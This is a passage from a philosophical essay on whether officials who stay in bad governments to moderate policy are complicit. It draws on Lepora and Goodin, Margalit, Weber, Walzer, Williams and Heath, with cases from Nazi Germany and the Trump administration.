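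Now suppose she persuades her superiors to narrow the law, which reduces its badness from 8 to 5. To do this she has to take charge of the drafting, which raises her contribution from 0.5 to 0.8. Her score is still 4 (5 × 0.8). The law is much milder, but she bears a larger share of the responsibility for it. Moderating insiders face this difficulty because they can rarely change a policy without becoming more important to it. Lepora and Goodin distinguish between "plan-makers", who help to design a wrong, and "plan-takers", who follow someone else's design. An official who negotiates the clauses is turning from a plan-taker into a plan-maker.

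The contribution factor also shows how far the replacement argument can reduce her blame. Lepora and Goodin call a contribution more central the more likely it is, judging beforehand, that the wrong could not happen without it. If there is an 80 percent chance that her colleagues would finish the law without her, there is only a 20 percent chance that her drafting is essential, which makes her contribution less central but doesn't remove it. A back-up assassin is complicit even if the first assassin kills the victim, because the first assassin's gun might have jammed.

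The numbers are only illustrations. Because shared purpose is a separate term in the formula, someone who shared the wrongdoers' purpose but contributed nothing could still get a high score. Lepora and Goodin would say that such a person is not complicit at all, so the formula makes sense only for people who have contributed something. It also leaves out the good a person does, except where she makes the wrong itself less bad. They consider other good separately, when they ask whether the act was right on balance.

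### Scoring Lösener and Moltke

Luban applies the four factors to Bernhard Lösener, who helped to write the Nuremberg Laws, and Helmuth James von Moltke, who opposed war crimes from inside military intelligence. In both cases the main wrong was terrible, and both men stayed freely and knew what the government was doing. Lösener later claimed that a civil servant could not leave the Nazi Party without personal catastrophe. Luban replies that nothing kept him at the Jewish desk, or even in the ministry, and that if he had resigned he would have lost his job but not been persecuted.

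The men differ in what they contributed. Luban finds that Moltke contributed nothing directly to the army's crimes, because he spent his working life trying to prevent them. If the wrong is instead Germany's war of conquest, Moltke might have helped a little by arguing that respecting international law was "good for the conduct of the war". But he chose that argument to persuade officers, and there is no sign that his advice helped Germany to fight. Lösener drafted the laws and their implementing decrees and worked on the commentary to them. Luban thinks this work comes close to making him a principal wrongdoer.

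Moltke and Lösener also differ in purpose. Moltke shared none of the regime's aims. Lösener wanted less persecution than the radicals did, but he had joined the party out of conviction and was content for Jews to be second-class citizens. If badness is set at 10 and both men are given full responsibility, Lösener might get 0.5 for contribution and 2 for shared purpose, for a total of 7 (10 × 0.5 + 2). Moltke might get 0.05 and 0, for a total of 0.5 (10 × 0.05 + 0). These figures are guesses, but no plausible ones would make Moltke more complicit than Lösener.

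Luban also considers the men's characters, which Lepora and Goodin leave out. He credits both men with courage and with having worried about whether to stay. This may affect what we think of Lösener as a person, but it does not change what he wrote.

Lösener's defenders could say that he only reduced the harm, because the clauses he fought for reduced the number of people the laws covered, and other officials would have drafted the persecutory clauses without him. Luban accepts that, on this view, the laws would have harmed more people if Lösener had stayed away. But if he also helped to write the persecutory clauses, he helped to cause that persecution, and Luban says both contributions are real and do not cancel out. Katz, who applies Lepora and Goodin's account to people who buy from harmful companies, similarly argues that a purchase can help to cause a harm that would have happened anyway.

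A full account of what a moderating official did has to include both the people she spared and the people harmed by the order she helped to write. The two contributions seem to cancel because people add up the results. If an official narrows an order so that it takes a benefit from 60,000 people instead of 100,000, and nobody else would have narrowed it, she has spared 40,000 people. That is the right figure for deciding whether she should stay, but 60,000 people still lose the benefit under an order she helped to write.

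### When presence counts as a contribution

An official may also contribute to a wrong without working on it, because carrying on at her post can normalise it. Luban compares this with the bystander effect. People who see something that might be alarming check whether anyone else is alarmed. If everyone is doing this, they may all conclude that nothing is wrong.

Adolf Eichmann said he had a "Pontius Pilate feeling", as though he were free of guilt, when he saw eminent men accept the plan to murder the Jews at the Wannsee conference in 1942. He had strong reason to spread the blame, so his account is weak evidence about his conscience. But respectable officials could plausibly have made murder easier for others in this way.

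Lepora and Goodin would count mere presence as complicity only if it could help cause the wrong, for example by leading the wrongdoer to think that the people around him approve. Luban adds that an official's presence may stop her colleagues from seeing that a policy is wrong. If she treats an abuse as acceptable after it has happened, she may also help the practice continue.

How much an official normalises a policy depends on who sees her at work and what they know of her views. Moltke objected openly in meetings, so his colleagues could not take him for a supporter, though the public could. Lösener used only practical arguments against the radicals, saying that a wider definition of a Jew would cause trouble for the regime. His colleagues may have concluded that even the moderates had no moral objection to the laws. An official who hides her opposition to keep her influence has to weigh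 the harm of giving that impression.

### Bad compromises and rotten ones

An official who bargains for exemptions is also making a compromise, and the Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit thinks there are some compromises nobody should make. In *Indecent Compromise, Decent Peace* (2006), he calls an agreement rotten if it establishes or maintains a political order based on systematic cruelty and humiliation. He defines humiliation as treating human beings as if they were not human. The victims usually have no part in the agreement.

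Other compromises may be merely bad. In his later book, published in German as *Über Kompromisse* (2011), Margalit's examples are a deal with dubious motives, a swap of trinkets for something valuable, and a bargain that exploits the weaker side. All are morally objectionable but may be justified if the alternatives are worse. A rotten compromise is never justified, though it may sometimes be excusable.

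Margalit is mainly concerned with agreements between states and groups, and he sets a high bar for calling a regime inhuman. In a talk, *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2009), he declined to apply the word to Iran's clerical government, though he thought it might soon deserve it. Commonweal, an American Catholic magazine, complained that his ban sounds simple but is ambiguous in several ways, since he finds compromise with Stalin's regime more acceptable than with Hitler's. Because that bar is high, most officials who disagree with their governments, such as one who gets an exception added to a harsh visa rule, face bad compromises at worst and can weigh them against the alternatives.

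Lösener is a harder case. Luban cites Margalit for the view that a compromise with Nazis to save people from death and humiliation is bad but not rotten. That fits the exemption Lösener won for some Jews in mixed marriages when the regime introduced the yellow badge in 1941. The Propaganda Ministry and the SS had pushed for the badge, and his exemption did not help to establish it. But at Nuremberg, in return for a narrower definition of who was Jewish, he helped to write the laws that made Jews second-class. By Margalit's definition that compromise was rotten, because it helped to establish the humiliation. So was the French police's agreement to arrest foreign Jews so that the Germans would leave French Jews alone for a while.

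In his lectures, Margalit admitted that it was an overstatement to say one must avoid rotten compromises come what may. One may accept such a compromise if, and only if, it prevents much worse cruelty and humiliation. Lösener might say that his compromise met this condition, because the radicals at Nuremberg wanted to persecute anyone with a Jewish great-grandparent. Whether it did depends on what Hitler would have signed without Lösener, which nobody knows.

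Margalit also limits how long people may put up with cruelty in the hope of ending it. The framers of the US Constitution allowed the import of slaves until 1808, and James Madison defended this as better than the old arrangement, which had no end date. Margalit thinks that improvement isn't enough to justify the compromise. In his view, nobody should accept systematic cruelty that will last beyond a generation unless there is no other way to prevent something much worse. Lösener was hoping for a permanent humiliation, so his plan would have failed this test even if it had worked.

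### Blaming someone who made things better

A moderating insider may find it unfair to be blamed. She made a bad law less bad, while people who refused to serve, to avoid complicity, did nothing for its victims. If she was right to stay, it is hard to see what anyone should blame her for. Blame may also discourage decent people from staying and leave the work to zealots.

She is right that a person who only reduces a wrong has not contributed to it. Lepora and Goodin open their book with a soldier in a war zone who asked a doctor whether he should use condoms when committing rape. The doctor had no doubt that the soldier had a duty not to rape, but answered yes, because an infection or a pregnancy would harm the victim further. Lepora and Goodin find it debatable whether that was the right answer. By their definition, though, the doctor was complicit only if the answer could have made a rape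 more likely, perhaps because the soldier took it as permission. Most of Moltke's work only reduced wrongs in this way.

Few officials can soften a policy without also working on it. Lepora and Goodin argue that such work is wrong "pro tanto", which means that contributing to a wrong counts against doing the work but may not settle whether doing it is right. It may still be the best thing a person can do, and they think it does her an injustice to deny either the wrong or the possibility that she chose the best option. They think it is more honest to admit choosing a lesser evil than to say that good intentions make the choice innocent.

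This reply is strongest when an official helps some people and harms others. A man with one Jewish grandparent had reason to be grateful to Lösener, but Lösener could not have answered the complaint of a man with four by pointing to the people he had exempted. The complaint would be weaker if the same people gained and lost. For example, if an official halves every prisoner's sentence under an unjust law, each prisoner has reason to be glad that she stayed.

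Even so, "blame" seems too harsh a word for someone who had no better option. It would be odd to reproach her for staying if nobody should wish she had left. But she still owes the people she harmed an honest account of what she did, much as Kutz's airmen owe it to the dead to remember them and feel regret. This obligation is part of what philosophers call a moral remainder. Lösener did not meet it, since his memoir dwells on his battles over exemptions and leaves out the rest of his work.

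## Dirty hands and Weber's ethic of responsibility

If an official can be right to stay and still owe something to the people she harmed, she has both done the right thing and wronged them. The best-known attempts to explain this are about politicians. In *Politics as a Vocation*, a lecture he gave in Munich after Germany's defeat and revolution, the German sociologist Max Weber (1919) asked what kind of person is fit to hold power.

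### Weber's two ethics

Weber thought a person could follow either of two principles. Someone with an ethic of conviction does what is right and leaves the results to God. Weber's example is a revolutionary trade unionist whose protests will strengthen his opponents and make his own class worse off. Pointing this out has no effect on him, because he will blame the world or other people's stupidity for the harm. Someone with an ethic of responsibility answers for the foreseeable results of his actions, including those that come about through other people's ordinary failings.

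Weber believed that conviction alone was not enough in politics, because politics relies on force. Good ends often require morally dubious means, and he thought no ethical theory could determine when the end justifies them. To be consistent, a person of pure conviction would have to reject all such means. But Weber noticed that people who preached love against violence would suddenly call for one last violent act to end violence for good. *The Problem of Dirty Hands*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, finds his contrast between conviction and responsibility too stark, since people who think some acts are always forbidden can still care about consequences in everything else they do.

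Weber wanted politicians to keep their convictions, because he thought power without a cause led nowhere. He suspected that nine out of ten people who boasted of their principles were windbags. But he was deeply moved by a mature person who feels responsible for the consequences of their actions and at some point says, "Here I stand; I can do no other." He concluded that only someone with both an ethic of conviction and an ethic of responsibility has a calling for politics.

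Weber says nobody can prescribe when to follow the ethic of responsibility and when to follow the ethic of conviction, so he gives an insider no rule for when to leave. Hagan Scotten had evidently reached the point where he had to follow his convictions when he resigned rather than drop the case against New York's mayor.

### The honour of an official

Weber had a separate standard for officials, who were to administer impartially and leave political fights to politicians. An official may object to an order he thinks wrong, but if his superiors insist, his honour lies in carrying it out "exactly as if the order agreed with his own conviction". Weber thought government would fall apart without this discipline. A political leader's honour, by contrast, lies in taking personal responsibility for what he does and never passing that responsibility on to anyone else. Weber therefore thought good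 officials made bad politicians, and that Germany had suffered from having too many officials in leading positions.

The moderating insider fits neither of Weber's roles, the official or the politician. She objects, as the official does, but after losing the argument she keeps fighting over the wording of the order. That is a politician's work, and it gives her some of a politician's power, but she doesn't take a politician's responsibility for it. Her minister signs the order and defends it in public, and few people outside the office ever learn what she did.

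Weber would presumably have told her to carry out the order or leave and go into politics. But his rule for officials makes sense only if their leader really answers for what they do. If he answers to nobody, an official who obeys him against her conscience can't assume that anyone is taking responsibility for the result.

### Walzer and the torture order

The political theorist Michael Walzer took the phrase "dirty hands" from a play by Jean-Paul Sartre, in which a Communist leader asks whether anyone can govern innocently. In *Political Action*, Walzer (1973) answers that nobody can. He argues that an act of government may be exactly right, judged by its consequences, and still leave the person who does it guilty of a moral wrong.

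He imagines a politician who wins office by promising to end a long colonial war. The politician goes to the colony's capital to negotiate and finds a terrorist campaign under way. His forces have captured a rebel leader who knows, or probably knows, where the rebels have hidden bombs that will go off in apartment buildings around the city within 24 hours. The politician believes that torture is always wrong, and said so angrily during his campaign, but he orders his men to torture the prisoner for the sake of the people who might otherwise die.

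Walzer thinks this politician has committed a moral crime and should believe that he is guilty, not just feel sad about what he did. His willingness to admit and bear that guilt is the only evidence he can give us that he is a good man, since someone who cared only about politics would pretend that his hands were clean.

A utilitarian might say that the politician is innocent but that guilty feelings are useful, because they make people slow to break good rules. Walzer replies that people are unlikely to keep feeling guilty once they accept that they have done nothing wrong. In his view, a moral rule still applies after someone has broken it for a good reason. When we break one, we usually offer excuses as well as reasons, and we admit fault by making an excuse.

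Walzer's main examples are about leaders, but he also describes a subordinate, a member of a firing squad who believes the execution is wrong but takes part for some overriding moral or political reason. Squads sometimes load a few rifles with blanks so that none of the men knows whether he fired a fatal shot. Walzer says that if this trick comforts the man, his opposition to the execution was never serious. An official might similarly ask herself how much it comforts her that someone else signed the order.

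### Williams on moral remainder and reluctance

Bernard Williams, in *Politics and Moral Character*, is more interested in the everyday wrongs of politics, such as misleading people, breaking promises and sacrificing the interests of deserving people to those of less deserving ones. He contrasts these with breaking a routine promise in order to save a drowning child. Once you have explained about the child, the person you let down has no reason to complain. But the victims of a political decision may understand the politician's reasons, agree that they were good, and still be right to say that he wronged them. Williams calls the wrong that is left over the moral remainder.

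He thinks a remainder is most likely when someone overrides a person's rights to bring about good results. Politicians are especially prone to this because they hope for such large benefits that they may override people's rights "for the sake of an outside chance". An insider who helps write a cruel law because she has a one in ten chance of softening it is taking that kind of gamble with other people's rights.

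Williams wants politicians who are reluctant to do wrong even when it is necessary, because he thinks nobody else is likely to refuse when it is unnecessary. No one has a special faculty for getting such decisions right every time, so people rely on habits of feeling and on what their colleagues are willing to hear. He also thinks reluctance is the correct response, because a wrong remains morally bad even when it is necessary. He sees no merit in politicians who are as ruthless as the others but unhappy about it.

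This is a good argument for having some moderating insiders. If every scrupulous official leaves, there may be nobody left who hesitates. Williams notes that a less ruthless group can sometimes hold out against more ruthless outsiders. But reluctance can wear off, as Newland found when her cynicism turned into numbness. Williams would no longer trust an insider to do such things once she had stopped minding them.

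Williams sets aside people who stay in a government whose decisions they oppose, though he does remark that the argument for working from within has "kept many queasy people tied to many appalling ventures". He also points out that nobody can treat resigning purely as a means to an end, because some of its effects depend on other people believing that it is more than a calculation. Elliot Richardson's resignation probably impressed Congress partly because he seemed to be keeping his word. And because resigning nearly always affects a politician's career, Williams thinks even the politician himself is bound to find it hard to tell whether he is staying for any reason besides his career.

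### Whether an act can be both right and wrong

The philosopher Kai Nielsen thinks the idea of dirty hands is confused. If an official chose the lesser of two evils, he argues, she did what she should have done, and she may feel guilty without being guilty. People who believe that some acts are always forbidden reject the idea for the opposite reason. They would say that the politician should not have ordered the torture, so the question of guilt for a justified act never comes up.

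Wendt (2026), in *The Conduct of Politics*, argues that an act can be right overall and still wrong somebody, without contradiction. This resembles Lepora and Goodin's view of complicity. A moral duty can give way to a weightier one without disappearing. If you break into a stranger's car because it's the only way to reach a hospital, you may have done the right thing, but you still owe the owner compensation.

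Wendt thinks guilt makes sense in such cases too, because a person can feel guilty for wronging someone without believing she made the wrong choice. He cites Olga Lengyel, a prisoner doctor in Auschwitz, where the Nazis killed any mother who had a child with her. Lengyel poisoned newborn babies to save their mothers, and later wrote that the Germans had "succeeded in making murderers of us".

Some philosophers reply that if an act was right overall, this account leaves nothing to feel guilty about. They have a point about the stranger's car, where paying for the damage seems to settle the matter, but their reply is less convincing in Lengyel's case. The disagreement makes little practical difference to an insider, because she still owes something to the people her work harmed, whether she calls it guilt or a debt.

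### A flattering story for collaborators

The idea of dirty hands could appeal to anyone who has served a bad government, because it gives him a much nobler-sounding reason for serving than fear or wanting to keep his job. He can say that he took on guilt so that other people would suffer less, and that his critics cared only about their own purity.

Walzer saw a danger in Weber's account of the politician, a "suffering servant" who gives up his soul to do good and suffers for it ever after. This politician lies, schemes and sends people to their deaths with a heavy heart, and tells everyone that they cannot know how much he suffers. They cannot know because he alone decides how much he must suffer for what he does. Walzer suspects such people of masochism, hypocrisy or both, and says that this suspicion is often wrong, but not always.

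The best reply is that a person has dirty hands in Walzer's sense only if the act was right. A politician's guilt may be evidence that he takes morality seriously, but not that he made the right decision. Walzer reads Machiavelli as offering no reward for "doing bad things badly", even with the best intentions. To claim dirty hands, Bernhard Lösener would therefore have to show that the Nuremberg Laws would have been worse without him, and his private anguish is no evidence of that. If they would have been no worse, he simply helped to do something terrible.

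The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a leader who inherits an unjust war and continues it for a while because stopping at once would endanger innocent people. That may be defensible, but only if he is also trying to change the circumstances that left him with that choice. Otherwise his appeal to necessity should "ring hollow". An insider who softens one cruel order after another for years, but does nothing to make the next one less likely, would fail this test.

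In his later essays, Walzer became much stricter and held that only a threat to a community's survival could justify dirty hands. Hardly any official who stays in order to moderate a government could meet that standard. Wendt thinks it is too narrow and would also count some lesser wrongs as dirty hands, such as a politician's justified lie to voters. Even on his view, the wrong has to be fairly serious, so the idea doesn't apply to an official who merely puts up with a policy she finds distasteful.

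### Whether a subordinate can have dirty hands

The politician in Walzer's example sought power and gave the order himself. Most insiders did neither, so a drafter who describes herself as having dirty hands may seem grandiose. Wendt is unsure whether politicians have dirty hands when they faithfully administer past decisions they condemn. The political theorist Jennifer Rubenstein prefers to say that aid agencies have "spattered hands" when armed groups exploit their supplies, because the dirt comes from what other people do.

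That phrase suits an aid worker better than a drafter, who writes the harmful clauses herself. *Political Ethics* (Thompson, 2018) argues that lower-ranking officials have more discretion than people usually assume, and that excuses which might work in private life are less plausible in an organisation. *The Problem of Dirty Hands in Democracies* (Nick, 2019) also concludes that many public officials have dirty hands along with their leaders.

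The insider also made a choice, though a different one from the politician's. Walzer thinks that most of us probably have a right to avoid positions where we might have to do terrible things, and that people who go into politics may have good reasons to give up that right. Unlike a conscript, an official who could resign without great danger, but stays because she hopes to do some good, has given it up too. She can't claim a politician's reasons for doing wrong and then say that she was only following instructions.

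A subordinate will find it harder than a politician to show that the wrong was worth doing. The philosopher Victor Tadros has defended joining an unjust war in order to make one's own side fight with more restraint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether one soldier could expect to restrain an army enough to make up for the people he would have to kill. The politician in Walzer's example could order the torture to stop. A junior official can draft a milder policy, but her superiors may discard the milder terms and keep the parts she made more effective.

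### Dirty hands in a democracy

Thompson objects that Walzer treats the problem as one for a leader's conscience, when in a democracy the leader acts in the citizens' name and with their implicit approval. If he lacks democratic authority for the decision, we should call it an abuse of power rather than a moral dilemma. If he has that authority, the citizens should ask how to hold him to account for what he does in secret, and what they owe the victims.

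This is awkward for a moderating insider, because the voters may have chosen her government for promising the policy she is quietly weakening. On Thompson's view, her private guilt would not make up for her lack of authority. She would need to show that her office entitled her to do what she did.

But citizens probably do not approve of as much as Thompson says. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that leaders who do such things often break the law or the promises that got them elected. It adds that hiring a debt collector does not authorise him to torture the debtor. Similarly, a vote for stricter immigration rules does not necessarily authorise every cruelty that officials commit while enforcing them. The philosopher Stephen de Wijze responds to objections based on democracy by arguing that democracy affects whether politicians must answer to citizens for their dirty hands, but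 that the underlying moral conflict is the same as it was for Machiavelli's princes.

An official may face a real conflict between her conscience and the government's orders and still have no right to resolve it in secret. Secrecy also keeps voters from learning what the government originally wanted to do, so she may be protecting its reputation as well as its victims.

### What an insider who stays should do

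In the dirty hands tradition, an insider's first duty is to admit the wrong. While she is in office, she may have to do this privately, because she would probably lose the influence she stayed for if she confessed publicly. But she should describe the order accurately to herself and to anyone she trusts. Arendt warned that people who choose a lesser evil may forget that it is still an evil. An insider who forgets this has lost the reluctance that Williams values. Once she has left and it is safe to speak, she can give the people she harmed the honest account she owes them.

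She should also accept some personal loss. Walzer wants politicians to accept a definite penalty for a definite wrong, but admits that no court or official can impose it. Neil Levy and Tamar Meisels object that it is unfair to punish somebody for doing what she had to do. If the citizens share the responsibility, it also seems hypocritical to single her out. Wendt's idea of compensation avoids most of this difficulty, because a person can owe compensation without deserving punishment. An insider could help the people her work harmed, for example by giving evidence for them later. She could also turn down promotions and awards for work she thinks is wrong. Turning them down would not help the victims, but it would make it harder for her to mistake her own ambition for a sacrifice.

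Finally, an insider who chooses to act like a politician should answer for the foreseeable results of her actions, as Weber's politician does when he says "these results are ascribed to my action". These include any foreseeable help that her careful drafting gives the order in court.

She may also have to admit that she was wrong to stay, as Newland now does. If Newland is right, her regret is more than the moral remainder of a good decision, because she had a better choice and didn't make it.

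## Whether an unelected official may restrain an elected government

An official's private guilt gives her no authority over an elected government, so an official who stays to moderate it needs some other reason for restraining it. The further her methods depart from her orders, the stronger that reason must be. Hiding a minister's papers, for example, requires a much stronger reason than telling him he is wrong.

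### Six means of restraint

Advising against a policy needs no special justification, since it is part of the job. An adviser oversteps if she distorts her advice to get the result she wants, for example by exaggerating the risk that a court will strike the policy down. The minister then decides based on false information.

An official can also insist on procedure by asking for an order in writing or sending it for legal review. The sociologist Jaime Kucinskas interviewed an official who could not find out where her instructions came from. According to The Scarlet & Black's *The Loyalty Trap*, her boss would only say, "Oh, the White House, the White House." She was entitled to ask, because an aide's wish does not carry the authority of a president's decision. A fair test of such demands is whether the official would also make them for a policy she liked.

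Delay is easier to defend when it gives somebody with authority time to act, such as a court that is about to rule. If the official hopes the minister will forget the policy or lose the next election, she is defeating his decision without contesting it.

When an official refuses openly, her superior can still dismiss her or give the work to someone else. The official has good grounds to refuse if the order is illegal or breaks the rules of her profession. Rudesill, in *Executive Autocracy Versus Professional Ethics*, points out that the professions of lawyers, soldiers and intelligence officers forbid them to take part in wrongdoing. A government lawyer who won't make a false claim in court is following a rule that applies under any president.

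An official who conceals her actions from her superior takes away his chance to overrule her. To justify the concealment, she would have to show that he had no right to make the decision, or that telling him would lead to grave harm before anyone with authority could prevent it.

An official who leaks breaks her duty of confidentiality as well as her duty to obey. A diplomat writing for AFSA, the American diplomats' union, says that arguing for a policy inside the system is a responsibility, but that doing so in public is "our doom". But a leak may serve democracy better than concealment, because it lets voters and legislators judge what the government is doing. An official could justify leaking if the wrong is serious, her internal objections have failed, and she reveals no more than she has to.

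### The "adults in the room"

In September 2018 a senior official in Donald Trump's administration published an anonymous article in The New York Times, *I am part of the resistance inside the Trump administration*. The official wrote that many of Trump's appointees were working to frustrate parts of his agenda "and his worst inclinations", and told Americans that there were "adults in the room". The official called the result a "two-track presidency", in which Trump praised autocrats while his officials punished Russia. Miles Taylor, who had worked at the Department of Homeland Security, identified himself as the author two years later.

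The journalist Bob Woodward described a more drastic case in a book published the same month. Gary Cohn, Trump's chief economic adviser, had taken a letter off the president's desk to stop him from pulling out of a free trade agreement with South Korea. The former national security adviser, H.R. McMaster, later seemed to confirm the story and called what Cohn did "wholly appropriate".

Defenders of unelected officials who restrain a president can argue that the officials swore an oath to the Constitution, not to the president. They can also appeal to public safety, because a president commands the armed forces, and an impulsive order could kill people before Congress or the voters could react.

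Neither argument fits these cases well. The anonymous author complained that Trump's impulses were "anti-trade and anti-democratic". An oath to the Constitution may require an official to resist an attack on democracy, but it has nothing to do with whether tariffs are a good idea. Cohn wasn't preventing an immediate disaster either. Withdrawal from the Korean agreement would have taken effect 180 days after notice, which left time to argue in the open. How much Cohn achieved is also unclear, since Trump could have asked for another copy of the letter. Trump signed a revised agreement with South Korea in 2018.

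The main objection to officials restraining Trump is that voters had chosen him and not his advisers, who had policies of their own. The New Republic's *I Miss the “Adults in the Room” From Trump’s First Term* notes that the defence secretary, James Mattis, opposed Trump's plan to reduce American forces in the Middle East. Trump had won his party's nomination by rejecting its orthodox views on foreign policy and economics. When his officials restrained him, they sometimes preserved the policies he had campaigned against.

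Secrecy made this worse because, while Congress can question a cabinet secretary and voters can remove a president, nobody could hold an unnamed official to account for actions nobody knew about. The anonymous author mentioned early "whispers within the cabinet" about the 25th amendment, which allows the vice-president and a majority of the cabinet to declare a president unable to serve. The amendment would have required them to put their names to that claim and, if Trump disputed it, to let Congress decide. The officials dropped the idea to avoid a constitutional crisis, but they still took over some of his decisions without meeting either requirement.

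### Priess on undermining a president

In *The Ethical Landmine of Undermining a President From Within*, Priess (2018) argues that secret resistance "may be the worst option of all". Priess, a former CIA officer, thinks an official who receives an order she dislikes should either serve faithfully or resign. Obeying respects the voters' choice and resigning preserves her principles, but she loses both moral benefits if she stays and undermines the president. He also asks where this would stop, since if an economic adviser may take the president's papers, it is hard to say why a White House intern may not.

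Priess recommends that an official who receives an illegal or unethical order argue against it as forcefully as possible. If the president had not understood the problem and withdraws the order, the official may stay. If he insists, she must resign and make sure Congress or the public finds out. Priess allows one exception, for a deranged president who orders a nuclear attack when there is no time to remove him lawfully. An official may then block the order, but she must come forward afterwards and accept the consequences.

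Priess's case against secrecy is strong, but he shows more clearly that secret resistance damages an official's integrity than that it harms the people affected. If hiding a letter really did prevent a disaster, those people would be better off than if the official had resigned. His rule also depends on what counts as unethical. An official who thinks a harsh immigration policy is unethical would have to leave, while one who thinks it merely unwise would have to enforce it faithfully.

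Officials can also put pressure on a president openly. According to Brown University, the Reagan administration announced lie-detector tests for officials with access to secrets. The secretary of state, George Shultz, told reporters that he would leave the day he was told he was not trusted, and the White House quickly backed down. Reagan knew what Shultz was doing and could have let him go instead. The political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson later criticised Shultz for threatening to resign when his own honour was at stake but not over the secret sale of arms to Iran.

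### The doctrine of neutrality

The choice between serving and resigning comes from the doctrine of neutrality, the "obey or resign" rule that Weber also applied to officials. Robert Armstrong, the head of Britain's Home Civil Service, restated it in February 1985, just after a jury acquitted Clive Ponting, a defence official who had leaked papers to an MP about the sinking of an Argentine warship.

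In his memorandum, printed in Hansard (1985), Armstrong asserts that the civil service has "no constitutional personality or responsibility separate from the duly elected Government". Officials must give ministers honest advice, whether or not it is welcome. Once a minister has decided, they must carry out the decision as energetically as if they had favoured it. They breach their duty if they withhold relevant information or delay a decision simply because they disagree with it.

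Armstrong made some allowance for law and conscience. An official who believes an order is illegal can take it to her department's lawyers. If a policy deeply troubles her conscience, she can appeal as far as the head of the department, but if the appeal fails she must obey or resign. Even after resigning she has to keep the government's confidences, so she could not fully follow Priess's advice to tell the world why she left.

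Armstrong's best argument is that a permanent civil service has to serve whichever party wins. Ministers need to trust that officials who worked for their opponents will work just as hard for them. If officials quietly weaken one party's policies, that party has good reason to replace them with loyalists when it returns to power.

Dennis Thompson attacked the doctrine the same year. According to PA Times' *It's Part of the Job*, he argued that administrative ethics is possible only if public servants apply moral principles to political life. He thought the doctrine ignored how much discretion officials have and wrongly offered them only two choices, when they could also stay and protest. His point about discretion is hard to answer. A minister may decide to deport more people without saying how officers should treat a sick child, so the officers have to decide that themselves. But this discretion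 entitles an official to make only the choices the minister has left to her, and Trump had not left the Korean trade agreement to Cohn.

The Canadian philosopher Joseph Heath gives officials more independence. Heath (2020), in *The Machinery of Government*, treats the executive as a branch of the state with its own claim to authority. Verret-Hamelin (2021), in *La vocation libérale du bureaucrate*, explains that for Heath only the legislature gets its legitimacy from elections. Public administration earns its legitimacy by upholding three liberal principles:

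- **Efficiency:** making some people better off without making anyone worse off.
- **Equality:** treating people equally before the law, deciding similar cases consistently and protecting people from arbitrary power.
- **Liberty:** not forcing people to do things merely for their own good.

In *Dirty Hands and Beyond*, Hall and Sabl summarise a later chapter in which Heath compares three models of the civil servant. Officials might simply implement what politicians decide, answer directly to the public, or serve purposes of the state that are partly independent of the government. Heath defends a qualified version of the third. He thinks officials must give great weight to the government's aims, but not treat them as their only duty. Verret-Hamelin adds that such a civil service can sometimes protect a country from the excesses of an elected government.

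Heath keeps these principles minimal because citizens disagree about more ambitious ideals of justice. On his view, an official could resist an instruction to audit only the president's critics, since that would be arbitrary, but could not resist a lawful cut in benefits just because she favours redistribution.

Heath's argument also offers little support for the "adults in the room". He has in mind countries like Canada, where senior officials stay on from one government to the next. Cohn and the anonymous author were Trump's political appointees, so they had less claim to independence than career officials, yet they seem to have acted much more independently.

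### What civil servants did in Trump's first term

*The Loyalty Trap* (Kucinskas, 2025), a study of career officials, draws on interviews with 77 people, 66 who were working for the government and 11 who had left before Trump. Kucinskas and a colleague, Yvonne Zylan, conducted 127 interviews in three rounds between March 2017 and March 2020. The largest groups came from the environment, health, justice and state departments.

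Kucinskas told the political scientist Matt Grossmann, in *How Bureaucrats Deal with Political Chaos Above*, that finding people to interview was difficult. Her researchers collected 391 surveys at two protest marches in Washington. Only 12 came from federal civil servants willing to be interviewed, and seven of them were interviewed. She found the rest mainly through professional contacts. Participants described themselves as centrists or Democrats, and no Republicans took part.

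Kucinskas and Zylan report in *Civil servant exodus* that about 80 percent of their interviewees felt a conflict between their values, their professional standards and their leaders' expectations. Most complied anyway. Some avoided the words "climate change" and called the same work environmental mitigation, though others said they changed their vocabulary under every new administration. Some kept records of conduct they thought wrong. Few said they had deliberately delayed work, because that went against their idea of public service.

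Only about five resisted openly. One was a lawyer who told appointees that a plan was illegal and refused to sign a document after someone edited it to mean the opposite of what she intended. She felt able to do this because a more senior Republican appointee was protecting her.

A senior official at the Environmental Protection Agency had a more typical experience. She said that in her office "mostly we held our nose and signed", according to *Accounting for Institutional Limitations on Agency under Trump*, on the Blog of the APA. When she did raise questions about ethics, her superiors took away some of her powers and had somebody else sign instead. Someone who stayed in her position to moderate the government would have lost the influence to do so after a few mild objections. About a quarter of the people in the study left the government during Trump's term.

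Kucinskas found few people who resisted, even though she had looked for people who might. But anyone who had secretly obstructed an order had good reason not to tell a researcher. *Walking the moral tightrope* (2023), a summary of an earlier paper from the study, mentions that people with supportive colleagues were more likely to delay or subtly undermine initiatives. The interviews can't show how common this was across a workforce that included many people who agreed with Trump.

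Kucinskas concludes that the professional culture of the civil service is "shamefully inadequate" for protecting democracy from an autocratic leader, according to a review by the political scientist Edward Page. A defender of neutrality could reply that these officials were respecting an election result. Both views are partly right, because the habits that keep officials from obstructing lawful policies probably also make them slow to recognise an attack on the law.

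*Ethical transgressions and moral courage in bureaucracies under pressure* (Kucinskas and Silveira, 2025) compares interviews with 79 American and 82 Brazilian civil servants. The Brazilians who took risks on principle under President Jair Bolsonaro tended to act together and in public, while the Americans were more cautious and acted alone. Open collective protest is easier to defend in a democracy than private obstruction, because the government can answer it and voters can take sides.

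### Did the first group moderate Trump?

Trump appointed mostly established Republicans to his first cabinet and loyalists to his second, so comparing the two terms is a rough test of whether the first cabinet restrained him.

A New Republic writer insisted in 2018 that there was "little evidence" that officials were restraining Trump, but admitted in 2025 that this was wrong. Trump's first-term tariffs were modest and often aimed at particular industries, whereas in his second term he started a trade war with most of the world. He also sent Marines to Los Angeles during protests against his immigration policy, which the writer believes Mattis would never have allowed. His health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., forced out the head of the country's disease control agency in a dispute over vaccine guidelines. The writer could not imagine Kennedy's first-term predecessor doing that.

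The argument is reasonable, since the president was the same man, but much else had changed. As the writer acknowledges, a few Republicans in Congress had been willing to defy Trump in his first term, and the conservative majority on the Supreme Court had since grown from 5–4 to 6–3. Trump had also been new to government in 2017 and had no trained loyalists to appoint. In 2024 the Supreme Court gave presidents broad immunity from prosecution for their official acts.

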